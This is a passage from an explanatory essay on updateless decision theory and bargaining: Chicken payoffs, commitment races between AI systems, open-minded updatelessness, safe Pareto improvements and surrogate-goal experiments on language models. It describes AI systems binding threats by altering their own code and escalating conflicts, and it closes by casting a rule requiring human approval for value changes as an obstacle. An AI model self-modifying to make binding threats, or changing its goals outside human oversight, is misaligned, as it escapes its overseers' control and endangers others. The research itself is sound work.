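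Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) keeps the prior but limits the damage it can do. In its example, an AI system starts out thinking that people are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows, and it will soon be able to tell which. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. In one version people care only about the world they live in, but in the other they care just as much about what the system would have done had their values been different.

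| Policy | Average if people care about their own world | Average if they care about both |
|---|---|---|
| Always puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Whichever people value | 95 | 95 |
| Whichever people do not value | 0 | 95 |

In the first version, a UDT system learns what people value and provides it. In the second, it makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies. Demski proposes treating the two hypotheses as parties to a bargain. The system guarantees each one at least what it would have got from a system that updates, then looks for a policy that improves on this for both by maximising the product of their gains. The guarantee rules out always making rainbows.

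A reader objected that if people care equally about both worlds, making rainbows everywhere is right, because rainbows take fewer resources. Demski answered that the probabilities describe people's uncertainty about their true values, and that people can avoid the catastrophe of a policy that might ignore those values completely. The method also fails when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Nothing can then benefit both, so the product of gains is always zero and the system has no reason to prefer any improvement, even one that would help every other hypothesis.

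In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski still argues that UDT does best when one judges a decision procedure by its average result over a whole problem, including the cases a predictor only imagines. But UDT needs someone to supply a prior, while CDT and EDT need only the agent's present beliefs. Demski calls this "a real cost", and one of the main open questions he lists is which mathematical truths the prior should contain. This is the same question as the one about f(n) nine years earlier. One possible fix is for the agent to keep a prior alongside her present beliefs and let both change.

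*Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from the AI safety training programme MATS, describes his shift away from perfecting decision theory and towards agents that do update. His new work uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific progress and another to represent progress in AI, to study when the first should trust the second.

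## Does fixing a policy early help or harm bargaining between agents?

Omega has no stake in whether an agent pays, but in bargaining the other side has its own aims and can also fix its policy early.

### The game of Chicken

Suppose the two drivers in Chicken have these payoffs, with the player's first in each cell:

| | Opponent yields | Opponent drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Player yields | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
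| Player drives on | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

Neither driving on nor yielding dominates, because each driver's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other will do.

A player who always finds out what her opponent will do and then chooses the best reply never crashes, but an opponent who knows she does this can exploit her. The opponent only has to commit to driving on, for instance by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where she can see it. She then yields and gets 1, and the opponent gets 5.

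She could commit first instead. Let *q* be the probability that the opponent yields to her commitment. If the opponent doesn't yield, they crash. Committing is then worth

5q − 10(1 − q) = 15q − 10

If she expects to get only 1 by waiting, she should commit when *q* is above 11/15, or about 73%.

Suppose two players each put this probability at 80%. Each expects 2 from committing and 1 from waiting, so both commit and each gets −10.

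They commit at 80% only because they think waiting invites exploitation. If the opponent's move didn't depend on whether the player had committed, a player who yielded would average 3q + (1 − q), which is 2.6 at 80%. Driving on would be better only if *q* were above 11/13, about 85%.

An EDT agent has a further reason for caution, because her own commitment can be evidence that her opponent will commit too. She commits only if the probability that the opponent commits, given that she does, is below 4/15. For exact copies that probability is 1, so both yield and get 3 each. The two players who crashed also made the same choice for the same reason, but neither had treated her own choice as evidence about the other's.

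### Commitment races

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore has a reason to commit before the others do, which leads to a commitment race.

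The order of moves in such a race depends on what each agent has learned about the other by the time it commits, not on which agent commits first in time. An agent can yield to a commitment that its opponent won't make until next year, if it has already worked out that the commitment is coming.

This is why thinking about an opponent can count as moving second. An agent who works out that her opponent will drive on is in the same position as if she had seen the steering wheel fly out of the window. The agent in Slepnev's number game settled for $1 because it could simulate a human who had written 9. Soto points out that even a rough guess about the opponent's incentives can have this effect. An agent who notices the danger may commit at once, before she works out something she would regret knowing.

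The April 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argued that an agent can resist this influence by not simulating the other side until it has committed. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining, more modest claim is that the essay's method might stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating to disaster.

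Agents who only want to protect themselves can also end up in a war. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other sets the limit at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

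For example, suppose two systems have $100 to divide, and the first can use at most $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first $33.33 and the second $66.67, which is two thirds of each one's maximum. If the first system considers the Nash solution fair and the second considers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fair, they demand $50 and $66.67, which add up to $116.67. Each then judges the other's demand unfair and punishes it.

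One objection is that serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI system could do it by altering its own code. A friend of his used to threaten, as a toddler, to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks how badly that would have gone if she could have made the threat binding. He had once resolved to be updateless, and he is glad he had no way to commit to it.

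### Two agents who both choose from their priors

A UDT agent does well in Chicken against an opponent who updates, because the opponent will yield if he can tell that her policy is never to yield. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski first describes a UDT agent as trying to move first in every game, then corrects this to wanting the *option* of moving first, since one possible policy is to wait and decide later.

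Two UDT agents can't both move first. Each wants to know how the other's policy depends on her own, but she has to work this out without updating on anything she learns. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision". The race also leaves the agents less time to decide, even though choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing one act.

Demski compares UDT agents to people who write their decisions on slips of paper without peeking. Other agents may also have to choose simultaneously, but they can use past experience to guess what their opponents will do. A UDT agent can coordinate with its other possible selves because they all share its prior, but two separate agents may not share one. People's beliefs mostly agree because people have learned from the same world, so agents who set that learning aside lose the main reason to expect agreement.

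Demski still thought it worth being updateless about observations but not about logic, and was uncomfortable treating the two so differently. This position is close to the proposal to update only on calculations.

Soto (2024) argues more broadly that updatelessness doesn't solve the problem. The essay's main claim is that no rule can tell every agent, whatever she believes, which information her acts should depend on. To see why, consider a game of Chicken in which a share *m* of opponents will drive on whatever the agent does, and the rest can read her policy and choose the best reply to it.

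| Agent's policy | Against a stubborn opponent | Against an opponent who reads her policy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield to anyone who drives on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Never yield | −10 | 5 | 5 − 15*m* |

Never yielding is better if *m* is below 4/15, or about 27%, so an agent whose prior puts *m* at 20% will never yield, while one whose prior puts it at 30% will. Two agents who both put it at 20% will crash into each other. They can't easily find the right value, because *m* depends on the policies that agents like them are choosing.

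An agent could try to learn more before committing, but there is always more to learn, and she has to judge what is safe to learn before she knows what it is. Soto expects superintelligent systems to face the same difficulty, because their opponents will be more complicated too. He thinks it less than 50% likely that most such systems will settle on the same degree of updatelessness or easily avoid commitment races.

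It is also unclear which kind of agent would last longer. An agent who never yields bets heavily on her prior and may be ruined if it is wrong. Soto compares her to a gambler who maximises expected wealth and goes broke sooner than a more cautious one. But an agent who always adapts may lose most of her resources to bullies.

### Does an updateless agent need to avoid information?

Yudkowsky replies to Soto that an updateless agent can learn anything and still act as her past self would have wanted. This applies to Chicken too, where she may drive on even after learning that her opponent has committed. Information could harm her only if someone punished her specifically for having it, and Yudkowsky thinks anyone who did so would end up worse off.

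Soto agreed with this account of updatelessness and admitted that calling updateless agents "scared" of information was something of a caricature. But the agent still has to decide from her prior whether to let her *act* depend on what she learns. If her policy is to yield when she learns that an opponent has committed, opponents have a reason to commit, but if her policy is to drive on regardless, she crashes into opponents who have already committed. Yudkowsky's answer explains how an agent can carry out her policy after learning more, but not which policy she should choose.

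One of Soto's readers suggested a policy between these two, which is to drive on against a committed opponent just often enough to make commitment unprofitable. Suppose the agent yields to an opponent who also yields, so that both get 3, but drives on with probability *r* against one who has committed. A committed opponent then averages

5(1 − r) − 10r = 5 − 15r

This is less than 3 if *r* is above 2/15, or about 13%. At 14%, the opponent averages 2.9 and would have done better to yield.

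The policy deters opponents who take it into account before they commit. It doesn't deter an opponent who committed earlier, guessing that she would yield, and against that opponent she averages −0.54 instead of 1. Soto added that an opponent might even punish anyone whose idea of fairness differs too much from its own.

Another reason for optimism is that superintelligent agents should be clever enough to avoid outcomes that are bad for everyone. Soto replies that intelligence helps most with tasks of fixed difficulty. Making a Go program stronger helps it beat a particular human, but not a copy of itself. Bargaining seems more like playing against a copy, because cleverer agents find better ways to coordinate but also better ways to trick each other.

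Kokotajlo has since become fairly optimistic, though he still counts the problem among his main priorities. He expects most real agents to have learned or evolved some defence against exploitation, which makes bullying less likely to succeed. He also suggests that an agent could avoid committing in ignorance by continuing to calculate while putting off detailed thought about what hostile opponents might do. This would require it to recognise dangerous thoughts before it finished them.

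### Is bargaining like logical counterfactual mugging?

Soto thinks that bargaining often has the same structure as logical counterfactual mugging. The critic who wanted agents to use all their calculations doubts that bargaining gives them a reason to ignore any. The game of Chicken supports Soto on one point and the critic on another.

Suppose an agent calculates that her opponent will drive on. Yielding gets her 1 and driving on gets her −10, so refusing to yield leaves her 11 worse off. She might still refuse because never yielding would have helped her if the calculation had come out the other way. The opponent would then have seen that she never yields and would have yielded, and she would have got 5 instead of 1. But if calculation alone settles what the opponent does, that case may be as impossible as an even digit of pi being odd.

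But committing early is a much worse bet in Chicken than it is with Omega. Omega's prize is a hundred times the payment, so paying looks good unless the agent is almost certain beforehand that the digit will go against her. In Chicken she risks 11 to gain 4, so committing is worthwhile only if the chance of a stubborn opponent is below 4/15.

Omega also doesn't change its policy in response to hers. An opponent in Chicken has the same reason to ignore the calculation as she does, and if both ignore it, they crash. Dai's paperclip and staple maximisers, by contrast, each expect to gain if both ignore the digit.

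Soto therefore seems right that the structure can arise in bargaining whenever one side can work out the other's move. But as his critic argues, this seems a poor reason to ignore calculations in Chicken, where ignoring them can produce the worst outcome for both sides.

### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent who commits early may not have thought of some of the opponents she will meet. *Open-minded updatelessness*, proposed in 2023, lets her revise her prior when she becomes aware of a new possibility. The reference page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

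The original example is a game of Chicken against a predictor who moves first. Suppose the agent has considered only predictors who choose the best reply to her policy. She decides never to yield, since such a predictor will then yield and she will get 5. When the predictor drives on instead, it first occurs to her that some predictors drive on regardless of what they foresee.

If she sticks to her original policy, she crashes. If she updates on what she has seen, she yields, but then any predictor who foresees this can exploit her. The open-minded agent instead asks what probability she *should* have given to stubborn predictors at the start, had she thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best with that prior. With the payoffs used here, she yields if the probability is above 4/15 and otherwise drives on.

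This protects her from some foolish early commitments, but others can still exploit her. Suppose that once she thought of stubborn predictors, she would put their probability at 30%. An ordinary predictor can then drive on just to make her think of them, and she yields and gets 1 instead of 5. The researchers who proposed the idea accept this, because she would have chosen to yield if she had been aware of stubborn predictors from the start. They also describe a version in which she keeps her old policy whenever changing it would let someone exploit her. In this example, she would then crash into the predictors who really are stubborn.

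Kokotajlo objected that the race to commit could continue in another form. If acting crazily makes other agents take crazy opponents seriously, and their revised policy is then to give in, agents have a reason to commit to crazy strategies early. The method also requires a way to set the prior the agent should have had. Nobody has a satisfactory way to do this for mathematical statements, so an agent that has just thought of a new statement and proved it has little basis for choosing that prior.

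### Safe Pareto improvements

A *Pareto improvement* makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that is a Pareto improvement no matter how they would have bargained without it. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair or who would have won.

One example is a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that someone gives an AI agent so that threats will target something harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann first published it in 2017.

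*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose Bob has told his agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is equally likely to work. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob is unharmed.

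Alice has to believe that Bob's agent cares equally about both threats. Even then, she has no particular reason to choose the harmless one. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to the harmful threat, but this might backfire if Alice doesn't know about the surrogate goal.

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models surrogate goals and tested the models on 101 scenarios. A simple prompt worked much less well than either fine-tuning (further training on examples) or a three-step procedure. In the procedure, the model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If so, it translates the threat into the ordinary threat it replaces, then answers the translation in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals. The procedure also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. The fine-tuning experiments all used GPT-3.5, an old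 model, so the comparison may not hold for current ones.

A safe Pareto improvement for Chicken has to do more than make a crash less harmful. If each player lost 5 in a crash instead of 10, committing would be the better choice whenever the chance that the opponent yields was above 60%, instead of 73%. Players would commit more readily and could end up worse off than before.

For this reason, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, look for a substitute game with the same strategic structure. Each player's payoffs must be a rescaled version of the original ones, and no outcome may be worse for either player than in the original game. The players agree in advance how each combination of moves in the substitute game will determine what they really do, and then write down their moves.

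They show that Chicken with a crash payoff of −9 and the other payoffs used here has no such substitute if the players can only coordinate their moves and pay each other. In every outcome except a crash, the payoffs add up to 6, the highest possible total. The players therefore can't raise one of these payoffs without lowering another, so 5, 3 and 1 must stay the same. Any rescaling that leaves those three numbers unchanged also leaves −9 unchanged.

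An outsider can make an improvement possible:

1. The players agree that, whatever they write down, they will really play an outcome worth 6 in total, such as both yielding.
2. They create a security that pays its holder 24 if both write "drive on" and nothing otherwise. Paying out 24 leaves them with −9 each, as in a real crash.
3. They sell the security to an outsider before they play and split the price.

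If the outsider expects each player to drive on one time in six, the security is worth 24 × 1/36, or 2/3. Each player therefore gains 1/3 whatever they write, and nobody crashes. But the players must be able to pay 12 each after a bad outcome, and they must not make other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by making the bad outcome more likely.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) use programs that can renegotiate when their demands conflict. An outcome is *efficient* if no player can gain without another losing. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, the programs guarantee each player at least the worst payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In Chicken that payoff is 1, so two aggressive programs would get at least 1 each instead of −10.

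That guarantee assumes that how aggressively each side bargains is fixed, but the prospect of renegotiation could make players more aggressive. Suppose renegotiation always turns a crash into 1 each. If the opponent yields, driving on gets 5 and yielding gets 3. If the opponent drives on, either choice gets 1. Two players who count on renegotiation therefore have no reason to yield, so they would get 1 each instead of the 3 each they could have had by both yielding.

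The agents also have to leave room for these agreements before they make commitments that rule them out, but a commitment race pushes them to commit before they have thought of the agreements. Developers could also rule out such agreements by accident. For example, a strict rule that an AI system must never change its values without human approval would stop it from adopting a surrogate goal when it can't reach anyone to ask.
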